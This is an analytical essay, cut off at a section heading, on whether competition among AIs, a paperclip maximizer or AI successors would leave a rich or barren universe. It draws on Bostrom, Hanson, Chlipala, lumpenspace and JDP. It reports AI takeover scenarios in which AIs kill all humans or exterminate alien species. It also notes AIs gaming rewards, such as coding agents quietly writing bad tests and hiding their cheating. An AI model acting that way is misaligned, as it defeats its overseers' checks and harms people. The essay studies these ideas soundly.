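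The example also assumes that the eudaemonic agents want their fun every year. Patient ones could work as hard as their rivals now and play later, without falling behind. But this helps only if the competition ends. If there is always another rival to worry about, patient agents end up like the ones Bostrom mentions, which must permanently suppress their inclinations to stay competitive.

### A world authority as the remedy

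One way to protect eudaemonic agents would be to stop the other kind from appearing. Software can check its copies for errors, so accidental mutations need not be a problem. But minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities, and a society could prevent this only by banning experiments and staying the same forever. Some people alive today would also happily give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves, and even a few of them would be enough to start with.

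Bostrom therefore proposes that a government tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that stay whole and conscious, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful without crowding everyone else out. He doubts that people who value such minds could preserve them simply by paying for them. Efficient agents might use their growing power to steal from the others or to get laws passed in their own favour. The descendants of eudaemonic agents might lose interest in being eudaemonic. And if a million people want playful minds to exist in the far future, each of them can leave the expense to the rest.

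A country could not do this alone, because countries that didn't tax outsourcing would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent AI or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. He thinks it could allow many forms of life and much experimentation, and intervene only when something threatened its constitution.

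He also has an answer to agentofuser's idea that the speed of light would let the parts of an interstellar civilization diverge. A singleton could give every mind it sent out a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants. It could also put off settling other stars until it knew how to do this reliably. If that worked, the civilization would vary only as much as the laws allowed, despite the distances between its parts.

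A singleton, a single power governing the whole world, could also make an oppressive regime worldwide and permanent. It would have no competitors to punish it for being harsh or dull. It could use the same power that protected art from competition to fill the galaxies with something trivial, such as cheesecake. Bostrom presents a singleton as the only way to stop competition from eliminating what humans value, but he says humanity may not face that danger, and he leaves open whether anyone should try to create a singleton now.

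He does describe another way eudaemonic agents might survive. A war over resources would probably be fought between shifting alliances, each including both playful and efficient agents. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a protected place on the winning side before anyone knew which side would win. This would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach much the same result, since a stable alliance of the victors would itself be a kind of singleton.

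### Poor, busy and possibly happy

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with much of Bostrom's forecast but thinks better of the lives in it. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads, or "ems" (short for emulations). Ems are cheap to copy, so wages fall close to the cost of staying alive and most ems have to work long hours. Hanson thinks such lives could still be worth living.

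*Superintelligence 18*, a 2015 post for an online group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes Hanson's comparison of people who reject this future to parents who disown a child. Foragers looked down on farming life, and farmers looked down on industrial society. Hanson says we would advise any of them to get to know their descendants before disowning them. He asks his readers to do the same by finding out what ems would enjoy and be proud of, and what ems would criticize about us. If people still reject the ems after that, he can't confidently say they are wrong.

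In the comments below the post, someone addressed as Robin, evidently Hanson, objects to comparing low-paid ems to slaves. He writes that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and that ems would also have no hunger, cold or sickness and would live in surroundings that look luxurious to us. Another commenter replies that an em who cared about luxury would lose its job to one that cared only about work. Hanson answers that the surroundings could still be luxurious as long as they were not too distracting. He seems to be right about this, because competition removes pleasures that interfere with work but has much less effect on those that cost almost nothing.

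It is harder to say whether the work itself would be pleasant. *Superintelligence 18* summarizes considerations on both sides from Bostrom's book. Employers would choose to copy people who like working, and ems would be free of injury and some other current causes of misery. If happiness makes people work harder, competition will preserve it, at least in the amount that is best for output, but nothing protects it if an anxious or indifferent mind works just as well. Bostrom also expects it would often be convenient to copy an em for one job and turn the copy off afterwards. He suggests that employers might select minds that liked being treated much like slaves, though an outside observer would have to decide how much their contentment was worth.

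Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they consider different periods, so both could be right. Hanson writes about the next great era after industry, and his ems are copies of particular people who begin with human feelings and a human sense of humour. Bostrom is more concerned with what would be left of such minds after a long period of competition, when they might have outsourced most of their thinking or lost consciousness. AIs built from scratch might not have human feelings to begin with, so Hanson's case is weaker for them than for ems.

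Poverty in this economy comes from unlimited copying, and another commenter suggested a way to limit copying. The law would treat a person and their copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income. Anyone could make a thousand copies, but they would all have to live on that one income. Critics pointed out that groups that spent their income on comfort would still have to defend it against groups that spent theirs on competing. The proposal therefore needs someone powerful enough to enforce the law on everybody, and one critic noted that this leads back to a singleton.

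### The case that competition favours intelligence

The argument so far has been that competition threatens everything that gives no competitive advantage. The philosopher Nick Land draws a more dramatic conclusion. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that most AIs would pursue the same means whatever their final goals, including self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. Writers on AI often call these means "Omohundro drives", after the researcher Steve Omohundro. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land says that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one, so there is no reason to expect a powerful AI to serve some arbitrary purpose from outside.

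Yudkowsky's account of the human taste for novelty fits this pattern, but he says people now pursue novelty even where it does nothing for their survival. Land's history may explain where final goals come from without showing that they must remain useful. Pollack finds the history plausible but does not think it obliges anyone to adopt Land's priorities. He writes that if nature is all there is and sets no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour.

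In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), a writer called lumpenspace developed Land's idea into a more detailed argument about selection. lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not make a mind kind, but disagrees about what would happen to such an AI among rivals that were also improving themselves.

An AI that wanted paperclips would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter counted as paperclips as its understanding of physics changed. It would have to go on wanting them after learning that the goal was an accident of its training. It would also have to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Yudkowsky's account of Gandhi and the pill explains why an AI would refuse such changes, and lumpenspace's point is that refusing them puts it at a disadvantage.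 Rivals that valued intelligence and power directly would not have this disadvantage, so they would win over time.

lumpenspace compares intelligence with a claw, which is useful to an animal with a particular way of life. Intelligence is useful in almost any way of life, and it can improve itself. On this view, an AI that covers space with copies of one thing has stopped improving, so it will eventually find itself "swarmed by better systems". People are supposed to show the same tendency on a small scale. Their ancestors had an urge to see what was in the next valley, and their descendants use large instruments to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. As minds become more capable, lumpenspace expects their goals to become broader and more abstract too.

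If this is right, the future would contain a great deal of science and engineering, and probably not much tiling. But that depends on how much an unusual final goal slows an AI's growth. Suppose that keeping track of what counts as a paperclip slows it by one part in a million, from 3% a year to 2.999997%. An AI that started with 99% of all wealth would take about 158 million years to fall to half, and growth at anything like 3% would have ended long before. Hobbies would slow an AI much more than an unusual final goal, because they use up time and resources every year. In Yudkowsky's account, the paperclip maximizer may not make any paperclips until after a long period of harvesting, so until then it could compete about as well as anyone.

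A paperclip maximizer becomes vulnerable when it starts turning resources into paperclips while its rivals continue to invest in power. Whether it could then hold its territory depends largely on whether defending a star system is easier than conquering one. If defence is easier, both a paperclip maximizer and a civilization of artists could keep their territory and use it for what they value.

Loving intelligence for its own sake could also be a handicap. Bostrom lists scientific discovery and philosophy among the things that competition might eliminate, because a mind that enjoys them may do more thinking than it needs to. A rival that did only as much research as improved its chances, and put its remaining resources into factories or weapons, would do better. Selection gives us good reason to expect winners to be as intelligent as the competition requires, but much less reason to expect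 them to value intelligence beyond that point.

### Whether selection would continue, and whether its products would be good

One commenter on lumpenspace's post questioned whether the competition requires much intelligence. The commenter argued that ants evolve slowly but are extremely successful because they fit their surroundings well. Simple software agents that copied themselves using almost no resources and took useful tricks from one another might overwhelm cleverer minds, as simple replicators have overwhelmed complex ones in some simulations. The reply was that ants do not compete with humans for control of the universe, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair reply about ants, but it would be harder to change conditions faster than software agents could adapt if they changed as quickly as the commenter imagined.

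Others doubted that understanding the world better changes what a mind wants. One wrote that physics students learn that reality is stranger than they could have imagined, but they don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex. Someone else answered that losing or gaining a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. lumpenspace thought the students were a poor test because a physics course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent. But the example does suggest that a new understanding of the world isn't always enough by itself to change what someone wants.

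A more serious objection is that selection might end. If one AI defeated all its rivals early and became a singleton, it would not matter that a better design could have beaten it later. One commenter thought this might not be very hard, since the largest organizations on Earth have controlled a growing share of the planet's resources over time. A stable singleton might exist before anyone settled space, and it would then expand into surroundings that were much the same everywhere.

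*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats the possibility of a singleton, a single AI that dominates all others, as the crux. lumpenspace argues that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, keep its descendants in line and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict. In the comments, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire each dominated their own world for a time, but broke up when they stagnated, and competition resumed among the pieces.

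Those empires are a weak comparison because they had neighbours and had to teach their purposes afresh to each generation of officials. An AI singleton would have no neighbours, and it could copy its goals exactly and check the copies for errors. It might need to keep thinking to stay safe, but it could devote one galaxy to security and research and use all the others for paperclips. lumpenspace's answer gives a reason to expect some intelligence to persist under a singleton, but we can infer little from it about how most of the matter would be used.

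Commenters also disputed that a world of ever-growing intelligence would be good. One pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, as there are endlessly many directions in mathematics, so we could know that intelligence will grow and still know little about what kind of minds there will be. The same commenter wanted a future without torture, in which freely growing minds sought one another out for love and play, and thought these wishes depended on the particular history of the human species. Competition would be unlikely to produce them anywhere else. For example, the society of Bostrom's outsourcers could keep becoming more capable forever, as lumpenspace predicts, and still contain nobody who felt anything.

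lumpenspace concedes that specifically human values are fragile, but is less willing to accept that all value depends on them, and thinks that understanding and beauty might flourish in minds very unlike ours. The post does not offer humans any protection. It concludes that a true superintelligence could still be a danger to people and might not care at all whether they lived or died, and in the comments lumpenspace denied having argued that peaceful coexistence was likely.

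## The argument that any capable goal-seeker needs science, engineering and many minds

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a paperclip maximizer eventually loses to rivals whose goals slow them down less. Other writers argue that even if the maximizer stayed in charge, its world would be full of activity, because making paperclips on a cosmic scale would take research, heavy industry and a great many minds to manage both. On this view, any AI that is good at pursuing a difficult goal would need science and other minds, even if it didn't care about science or company.

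### Boredom as a tool

Tim Tyler, a LessWrong commenter, made an early version of this argument in reply to Yudkowsky, who holds that a mind without the human taste for novelty would settle into repetition. Tyler answered that some kind of boredom is useful to nearly any agent with a goal, because goal-directed systems often get stuck on one thing and so fail to reach their goals. An agent that has to do science, invent technology and build spaceships will need to notice when it is getting nowhere and try something else, whatever its goal.

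Tyler's example was a machine that mines gold. It would never get bored of digging holes, but it would get bored of research that had stopped producing results. He thought evolution gave humans boredom for the same reason, as a rough way of searching efficiently. If so, engineers would not need to work out how human boredom works and copy it into their machines, because capable machines would develop something similar by themselves.

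Another commenter pointed out that boredom can also mislead. A professional poker player on a year-long losing streak may still be playing the best strategy anyone knows, and would only do worse by changing it out of frustration.

Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation does not produce anything like human boredom. Tyler answered that the paperclip maximizer in Yudkowsky's essay repeats itself only because it has run out of things to find, whereas an agent facing a largely unexplored space has good reason to keep exploring. They were mostly describing different stages of the same search, but the disagreement matters because the first stage, exploration, might last a long time.

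### When the best method keeps changing

If payoffs never change, as with the levers, the first stage takes up a negligible share of a long future. Suppose instead that an AI runs a factory using the best method it knows, and that every so often, without warning, a different method becomes better. The AI can find this out only by running a test. Let *c* be the cost of a test, *d* the daily loss from using an outdated method, and *L* the average number of days between changes. If the AI runs a test every *s* days, testing costs it *c*/*s* a day. Changes come once every *L* days on average, and each goes unnoticed for about *s*/2 days, so outdated methods cost it about *ds*/(2*L*) a day. The total,

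*c*/*s* + *ds*/(2*L*),

is smallest when

*s* = √(2*cL*/*d*)

This approximation is good as long as tests are much more frequent than changes. The formula doesn't include the length of the AI's future, so an AI with a billion years ahead of it should test as often as one with a few thousand, and both should keep testing throughout.

The table assumes that a test takes one day's output and that an outdated method loses a tenth of each day's output.

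| Average time between changes | Best time between tests | Share of time spent testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days (about 3 years) | 141 days | 0.71% |
| 100,000 days (about 270 years) | 1,414 days | 0.071% |
| 10 million days (about 27,000 years) | 14,142 days | 0.0071% |

Tyler is right that exploration never stops in a changing world, but it may still take up very little of the AI's time. When changes become a hundred times rarer, the share of time spent testing falls to a tenth of what it was. If a test would use more resources than a better method would gain before the next change, the AI should not test at all.

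Testing also doesn't always lead to anything new. If the same three methods take turns at being the best, the AI will run the same three tests forever, which a visitor would find monotonous. It will keep inventing only if it meets problems that none of its old methods can solve. People who expect a paperclip maximizer to create a rich world think such problems will come partly from making paperclips and partly from the dangers of space.

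### What a paperclip industry would need

In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts that a paperclip maximizer would be a catastrophe for humans but suspects that its world would be "surprisingly rich". The maximizer would need enormous quantities of steel, and therefore better ways to extract and process ore, missions to other planets, the energy to power them and enough intelligence to coordinate everything. Arun thinks there might even be play and art, if creative thinking depends on them.

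Such an industry would face some serious scientific questions, including whether Arun's machines could reach iron beyond the solar system and whether they could make it economically by fusing lighter elements, as stars do. The Earth is about a third iron, but the Sun, which is nearly all hydrogen and helium, is 333,000 times as heavy. An AI would therefore gain far more iron by learning to fuse light elements than by perfecting mining, which gives it a strong reason to become very good at nuclear physics.

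A commenter who disputed Yudkowsky's "nope" in 2022 said a paperclip maximizer would solve mathematical problems, study its own history (which includes ours) and play games to prepare for meeting aliens or for trouble among its own parts. The commenter predicted that one could write more interesting books about its lifetime than all the books humans have written so far, largely because it would solve harder problems than we do.

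These predictions assume instrumental convergence, but Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that the idea can predict much. Arepo argues that the concept has always been unclear, and that it belongs to a family of sweeping predictions that were made before there was any evidence and have mostly failed. The essay is mainly about forecasts of AI takeover, but the criticism applies to hopeful forecasts too. Even if every capable AI needs *some* physics, we can't infer whether it needs a century of physics or a billion years of it. Steelmaking in particular looks like a problem an AI could finish.

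Arun's case for play, friendship and culture depends more on how the machines are organized. If they all ran identical software, they might cooperate almost perfectly. But the AI might deliberately vary their software so that it could compare their methods and keep the best. Some of the machines would learn to work together, and might form lasting partnerships and communities. Arun expects that something that functions like love, friendship, tribalism or hatred could develop, whether or not the machines felt anything.

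The essay compares this to evolution, whose only "instruction" was to multiply, yet which produced consciousness, music and everything else we value. This is a good reply to the claim that a barren goal must produce a barren world. But evolution could not plan, so it left people with urges, such as the taste for novelty, that often do nothing for reproduction. An AI that wants paperclips can design its workers without urges that don't help make paperclips. The comparison fits better if nobody enforces the goal. Arun writes that machines that devoted slightly less to paperclips and slightly more to copying themselves would then take over, and paperclip-making would linger as a useless inherited habit. That future could turn out as well or as badly as any other competition among AIs.

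### Why intelligence would have to spread

Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that a paperclip maximizer would have to fill its territory with intelligent minds, because paperclips can't defend themselves against threats such as a rival or an exploding star. He also argues that these minds would be distinct individuals. The futurist Ray Kurzweil regards the conversion of lifeless matter into intelligence as the ultimate destiny of the universe. If Chlipala is right, a machine that cares only about paperclips would partly bring this about.

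The argument starts from the premise that we know little about the universe. An AI that starts with our knowledge should expect surprises, from nature and from competitors it may not have met yet. An animal can get by on instinct while its surroundings stay familiar, but it needs something more flexible to survive a new kind of ice age. Similarly, a mind that understood only paperclips would be badly prepared for an unforeseen attack. A competent maximizer would therefore invest in general intelligence.

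So far, the argument allows for a single mind surrounded by a vast number of paperclips. But when communication is slow, engineers move computers closer to the information they need. Trading firms, for example, pay to keep their machines in the same data centre as the stock exchange. An AI that spans a galaxy would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because no signal can travel faster than light. In a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, sending a question from one edge to the other and getting an answer would take 200,000 years, about two thirds of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

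An attack can travel almost as fast as a warning about it. Suppose a hostile fleet flying at 99% of the speed of light passes a guard post four light years from a star, and the guard immediately sends a warning. The warning reaches the star after four years, and the fleet arrives 15 days later, which leaves the inhabitants no time to get instructions from another star. A simple automatic weapon might be enough against a familiar kind of fleet, but dealing with a new threat requires something at the star that can think.

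Chlipala then argues that these scattered minds would be individuals. The parts of a person exchange information so quickly and cooperate so well that we can usually treat them as one agent. People in a society are much less closely connected, so they remain separate agents. Minds at different stars would be even less closely connected. News of any event would reach them at different times, so they would have different information, and a small difference in what they knew could lead them to very different plans.

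Finally, the minds would specialize, because conditions and dangers vary from place to place. A mind with only the skills it needs could make routine decisions using fewer resources than one with every skill the civilization has. If two factions competed, Chlipala expects the one whose minds suited their surroundings to win.

The argument gives better reasons to expect many minds than to expect those minds to differ. Stars and planets come in a limited number of kinds, so a few hundred standard designs might be enough for a whole galaxy. Storing a rarely used skill also takes very little of a star's energy, so minds may not need to specialize. Chlipala acknowledges that the amount of diversity depends on how much the surroundings differ. To the worry that all these minds would still share one goal, he replies that identical twins might give the same answers to any survey of their values and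 are still two people, whose personalities can diverge if they grow up apart. This is a fair point about individuality, but a galaxy of billions of twins would still have less variety than most people hope for.

### Whether the AI could trust its own guards

Minds that can make their own decisions can also change their goals. One commenter on Chlipala's essay pointed out that the maximizer would have to solve the alignment problem for its own creations, making sure they all kept wanting paperclips in circumstances the maximizer could not foresee.

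An AI that had solved this problem could safely make as many brilliant guards as it liked, all devoted to paperclips. Without a solution, it could give its guards freedom and accept that some would eventually drift away from its goal, which would make the future more varied but less useful to it. Or it could keep them few, dull and closely watched, and accept that a surprise attack would sometimes destroy a star system's worth of paperclips. The AI might prefer those occasional losses if a rebellion could take a whole galaxy from it. It would therefore have to weigh its need for local intelligence against its fear of what local minds might do.

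### Minds that feel nothing, or suffer

Other commenters asked whether we should be glad if these minds existed. One found some comfort in the argument but would still prefer an empty universe to one full of minds constantly anxious about guarding paperclips. Another suggested that the minds might live in torment because it made them better guards, or might not be moral patients.

Chlipala replied that the traits that make something a moral patient are effective ways of organizing a mind to make good decisions, so capable AIs with many different goals should produce those traits. He also asked what torment would mean for a mind that did not evolve as ours did. He argued that most people do not share evolution's "goals" but don't think this makes its products worthless, and asked why the products of a paperclip maximizer should be any different.

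The same disagreement came up in 2022, after the commenter predicted all those interesting books. Yudkowsky answered that he was not sure anybody would be there to see that future, and that there would definitely be nobody to be happy about it. The commenter suggested that happiness might be a signal a mind uses to track its progress, in which case many kinds of mind would have something like it. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake. He argued that people who are confused about consciousness define it as something simple, such as tracking progress. Because simple things like that are useful to almost every mind, almost every mind would then seem to be conscious, even though the definition had missed what consciousness really is. Another participant, who shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, still thought it hard to be extremely confident that AIs would lack experiences worth caring about, since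 nobody knows why humans have them.

That last position seems the most reasonable. But even if useful minds have feelings, their usefulness gives no reason to expect pleasant ones. A guard might perform equally well out of fear or enthusiasm, and the AI would choose whichever led to more paperclips. The argument from usefulness makes a better case that the future would contain many minds than that those minds would have good lives.

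### A rival that never quite loses

*The Last Paperclip*, a short story, depicts such a future. In a note, the author calls it an attempt to make the best case that a superintelligent AI is good enough if all we ask is that it be "interesting", and says they do not want anyone to build a paperclip maximizer.

Two AIs are at war. A wants paperclips, and D serves humanity. Once either holds a star system, the other can hardly get a foothold there, because moving forces between the stars takes so long. A slowly gains an advantage because it happens to be expanding towards the part of the galaxy with more matter. But D's probes can copy themselves, so A cannot win completely while even one probe survives, and it has to keep fighting for the rest of its existence.

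An enemy that learns supplies what the factory example lacked, because it keeps finding new ways to defeat old methods. It also affects what kind of minds A builds. Making paperclips is not very hard, so most of A's probes don't need to be brilliant. But they may run into D's forces, strange stars or unknown aliens, and have to act before instructions can reach them, so they can't be much less intelligent than a human. Some explore, some fight, and others herd the clouds of paperclips to keep them from collapsing under their own gravity. The probes tell stories about their lives because the stories carry useful information back to the rest of A. They also disagree about the best design for a probe. Nobody can settle the question, and they sometimes fight something like religious wars over it, though never long enough to endanger paperclip production.

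One reader was convinced that any AI that needs to produce things on a galactic scale would have to be well above boring. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that someone could write an interesting story about a paperclip maximizer. This reader thought his point was that nobody *inside* the story would find it interesting. Much of the excitement would also be dreadful for those involved, since A exterminates a trillion alien species along the way.

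The explorers and fighters are interesting characters, but the vast majority of A's probes are makers, which fuse hydrogen into lithium and turn the lithium into paperclips. Chlipala leaves open how much matter would go to minds rather than other uses, and says it depends on how strongly circumstances favour a rapid response to new threats. Suppose a maximizer controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars and gave only 0.1% of it to exploring, fighting and thinking. Those activities would still have the resources of 100 million stars, vastly more than humanity has ever used, while the other 99.9% would become paperclips. As with Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, how one judges such a future depends on whether one counts the total resources given to these activities or their share of the whole.

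### Whether selection would take over

Even in the story, the inventive period ends. When the raw materials run out, the probes start turning one another into paperclips. If two probes meet and there is no other way to decide which survives, the one that has made more paperclips does. The last probe waits beside a black hole until it has used up all the energy, then dismantles itself.

One reader of *The Last Paperclip* objected that once the probes began to consume one another, natural selection should favour any that cared more about surviving than about paperclips. These would kill the rest, and a new cycle of life would begin. If so, a maximizer could never finish its work, because its machines would evolve away from its goal first.

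Another commenter replied that evolution requires copying, inherited differences and selection, and produces interesting results only when all three fall within certain limits. Outside them, a population may stop changing, die out from accumulated errors or go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers who try to evolve rich behaviour in computers constantly run into this, and novelty tends to disappear early and permanently. The probes would be a particularly poor starting point because they could check every copy for errors with a digital signature, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on, and the distances between them would protect weak probes from strong ones.

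The probes would also go through very few generations. If each probe builds ten copies of itself, the eleventh generation is large enough to put one at each of 100 billion stars. By comparison, a few hundred thousand generations separate us from the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees. More generations of probes could follow once the galaxy was full, but only if the probes kept replacing themselves with new copies instead of repairing the old ones.

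This reply is convincing for probes that a careful designer has built to resist change. The probes in the story are less protected because they repeatedly redesign themselves to suit the places where they live. If A needs them to adapt, it has to let them vary, so the reader's objection still partly applies.

### How long the surprises would last

The whole argument depends on the AI continuing to meet dangerous surprises that only flexible minds can handle. As long as it does, it has to keep such minds, however little it cares about them. If the surprises stop or become rare enough, it has as much reason to convert the minds that guard it into paperclips as anything else.

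The premise is very plausible during the early expansion, because nobody knows what is out there and an AI would be foolish to assume there was nothing. It becomes less plausible with time. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from one another, and in something over 100 billion years nothing from outside our local group of galaxies will be able to reach us. An AI that had searched its own galaxies thoroughly by then could be fairly sure that it would never meet a stranger. Stars should still be burning long after that, since the last ones should burn for about 100 trillion years, roughly a thousand times as long. In *The Last Paperclip*, D's surviving probes remain a threat, but the plot stipulates their survival, and a maximizer that defeated every rival early would have no such enemy.

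The AI's exact goal also matters. If it wants as many paperclips as possible to *exist*, it has to protect the ones it has made, perhaps forever. If it only wants to have *made* as many as possible, it needs guards for its raw materials and factories, but not for finished paperclips.

The most lasting source of trouble may be the AI's own machines. Arun compares a paperclip civilization under central control to a single organism, whose parts would cooperate as selflessly as the cells of a body. But some machines would go rogue, as cells sometimes turn cancerous. The civilization would destroy most of them and might leave the rest alone when hunting them down would take more resources than tolerating them. A small ecosystem of rogues could then survive, becoming harder to find as the civilization's defences improved. Some biologists think certain viruses began in a similar way, as pieces of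 genetic material that escaped from cells and became able to copy themselves. An AI with good enough error-checking might never have this problem. Otherwise, the rogues might become the most inventive creatures in its galaxy, and it would have to keep inventing new defences long after its last outside enemy was gone.

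## The argument that AIs raised on human culture would share some human wants

*Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay by a LessWrong writer known as JDP, argues that AIs raised on human culture could well want discovery, company or play for their own sake. Such AIs would have no reason to give these up once they were safe, whereas a maximizer that keeps inventive minds only to guard against threats could dismantle them when it had nothing left to fear. People use the word "doom" for at least seven different outcomes, and JDP insists on distinguishing between two in which every human dies. In one, AIs with a temperament close to ours replace us and settle the universe, and in the other, a paperclip maximizer does.

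### A successor worth 70%

JDP calls the first outcome an atrocity, but values the civilization that follows at about 70% of what humans could have achieved. The figure is a guess that deliberately favours humans. It applies only to a successor that starts from a model trained on human culture, finds humanlike things rewarding and keeps seeking new things to learn.

The difference between the two outcomes affects which risk JDP would take in a hypothetical choice between two buttons. The first button pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and leaves the survivors without the easily mined fossil fuels they would need to industrialize again. The second continues development, with a 10% chance that AIs kill everybody and take over the universe. A population of 580 million lasting a million years on Earth would live 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>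 years in total. Bostrom's lower estimate for human life across the reachable universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years, more than ten billion billion times as many. JDP would press the second button if the AIs were recognizable successors, and the first if they were paperclip maximizers.

The arithmetic does not quite support that switch. If everything else goes equally well and the world after the war has almost no value, the first button preserves 85% of the possible value on average. The second preserves 97% if the successor is worth 70%, and 90% even if the AI is a paperclip maximizer. Someone who presses the first button to avoid the maximizer must therefore care about something besides the expected total, such as the survivors of the war. JDP says that people are not pure maximizers of total welfare, and that a successor shouldn't be judged acceptable merely because a tiny fraction of an enormous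 universe is still a lot.

### Conscious, sociable and having fun

JDP judges whether a successor would be recognizable using a description from Yudkowsky, who told an interviewer that a valuable future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". JDP breaks this description into parts and gives each a rough probability. In the table, "wireheading" means tampering with the source of one's rewards to get them without doing the work.

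| Would AI successors... | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| be conscious? | 80% | Language models already show signs of self-awareness |
| be many minds? | 90% | Distance divides them, and many copies look more economical than one giant mind |
| care about each other? | 99%, if they want fun | Games need willing partners |
| get bored? | 90% | Agents need a way out of loops |
| avoid wireheading? | 80% | Agents that cheat themselves fail at long tasks |
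| keep seeking things to learn? | 90% | Successful agents so far have done so |
| feel that they choose freely? | 50%, not counted | Companies train models not to claim an inner life |

The estimate for consciousness depends on how people build the AI. JDP pictures an advanced agent as a neural network that understands the world, joined to a tree search that works through possible sequences of actions, as a chess program does. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program's search feels anything, so the more of an AI's ability comes from search, the less likely it is to be conscious. Language models can correctly answer questions about their own earlier intentions. JDP takes this as a sign of self-awareness but leaves open whether they feel anything.

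It is harder to judge whether AIs would care about each other. People show much of their caring through grief, but a mind with backups loses little when one copy is destroyed, so JDP looks at play instead. People spend hours on video games with no prospect of money, mates or status, so a successful game is evidence of what people enjoy for its own sake. AIs that also enjoyed such things would want to enjoy them together, and would have to make sure the other players found the game worth joining.

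This seems like weak support for the 99% figure. JDP chose video games as evidence partly because they are a solitary activity, which suggests that a mind can have a great deal of fun alone. One commenter asked whether the argument assumes that multiplayer games are better. Members of a chess club need one another as opponents, but they don't necessarily care what happens to anyone after the match. JDP grants that cooperating to have fun is not quite kindness.

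On wireheading, JDP compares AIs to people who know how to get heroin but mostly choose not to, because they have learned to fear its effects. An AI might learn something similar if its training began with tasks where cheating on a small step ruined the larger plan. JDP finds it encouraging that AIs already cheat so often, since developers may have to solve the problem thoroughly before they can build capable agents. A commenter suggested that developers could instead patch each form of cheating as it appeared, until the AI was clever enough to hide the rest. The reply was that no patch stops a coding agent from quietly writing bad tests for its own code, and that checking everything by hand would defeat the purpose of using it. But the commenter also proposed having AIs check one another, which is how companies get useful work from people they don't fully trust. If that works, developers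 could build very capable agents without solving the problem.

### Boredom as a way out of loops

JDP's account of boredom bears most directly on whether the future would be dull. Yudkowsky treats the taste for novelty as one human want among many, and one that an AI would probably lack. JDP thinks this puts boredom in the wrong category, because boredom seems to regulate the whole mind, whereas a taste for fat is a want for a particular thing.

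On this account, part of the problem is that Yudkowsky relies on a theory of rational choice that assigns each outcome a score. In the theory's simplest form, the score does not depend on what the agent has just been doing, so that form cannot describe somebody who misses summer in winter and winter in summer. Later versions let the score vary with circumstances, so they can describe a bored agent, but they do not explain what makes it bored.

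JDP explains boredom by comparing it to a safeguard against a common fault in language models. A model writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If it happens to write the same word twice, it becomes more likely to write it a third time, and each repetition makes the next more likely, so the model can get stuck. A working agent needs some mechanism to detect this loop and break it. JDP suggests that human boredom is the same kind of mechanism working over several timescales at once, so that it can interrupt a repeated phrase or a repeated way of spending the day. Boredom may also push a mind to explore more when it has stopped learning. Any capable agent built on prediction would probably have some version of it.

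This argument is more specific than Tyler's argument that boredom helps a machine stop fruitless research, because it is based on a fault that real systems have. But a mechanism that breaks loops can be very crude. A rule against writing the same word five times in a row would prevent some loops without being a love of novelty. JDP allows for this, and chose 90% partly because some versions of boredom would have no value to us.

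The mechanism also governs what the AI *does*, which can be very different from what it makes. People who can't bear assembly-line work still build assembly lines. Similarly, an AI could live a varied life, never having the same thought twice, while automatic factories it had set up around a billion stars turned most of the matter it controlled into identical paperclips.

JDP's working assumption is that people learn most of what they do because it is useful, and that AIs would find the same things useful. Another commenter replied that much human behaviour is a by-product of something useful, and that future AIs might do the useful thing in another way and never acquire the by-product. The mind Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which calculates the value of information but feels no curiosity, would be an example. If music and jokes are by-products of how human brains learn, an AI that learns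 differently might have neither.

### Multiplying the estimates

Leaving out free choice, JDP multiplies the other six estimates:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

JDP lowers this to about one in three because the list does not cover everything people might care about. JDP also multiplies the chances of each part failing and gets one in 2.5 million for the classic paperclip future, in which nothing of value survives, but thinks that figure is too extreme and asks readers to take the numbers "seriously but not literally".

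As a commenter pointed out, both products assume that the parts are independent, which they almost certainly are not. By JDP's own account, an AI that relies heavily on search is less likely to be conscious, and it may also be more prone to wireheading. Without that assumption, the six estimates are compatible with anything from a 29% to an 80% chance that every part goes well, and from a zero to a 1% chance that every part goes badly. The figure of one in 2.5 million therefore comes almost entirely from assuming independence. It also mistakenly applies JDP's 1% chance that AIs won't care about each other to a case where there is only one AI, which has no others to care about. Correcting this alone raises the result to one in 25,000.

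Another objection is that the listed traits do not rule out a paperclip maximizer. An AI could be conscious, spread over many cooperating minds, quick to break out of loops and always learning, and still want paperclips. The list describes the successor's mind but mostly leaves out its goals.

Commenters also disputed how much a partial success would be worth. JDP treats a future that fails part of the test as less valuable but possibly still good. Yudkowsky thinks losing a single essential part can ruin everything. On his view, the relevant number is the chance that at least one part fails, which is 54% on JDP's estimates. A commenter who shared that view imagined successors with every human value except happiness, who were varied, complex and permanently miserable. The commenter thought the 70% figure was at least ten times too high.

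### Children, corporations and strangers

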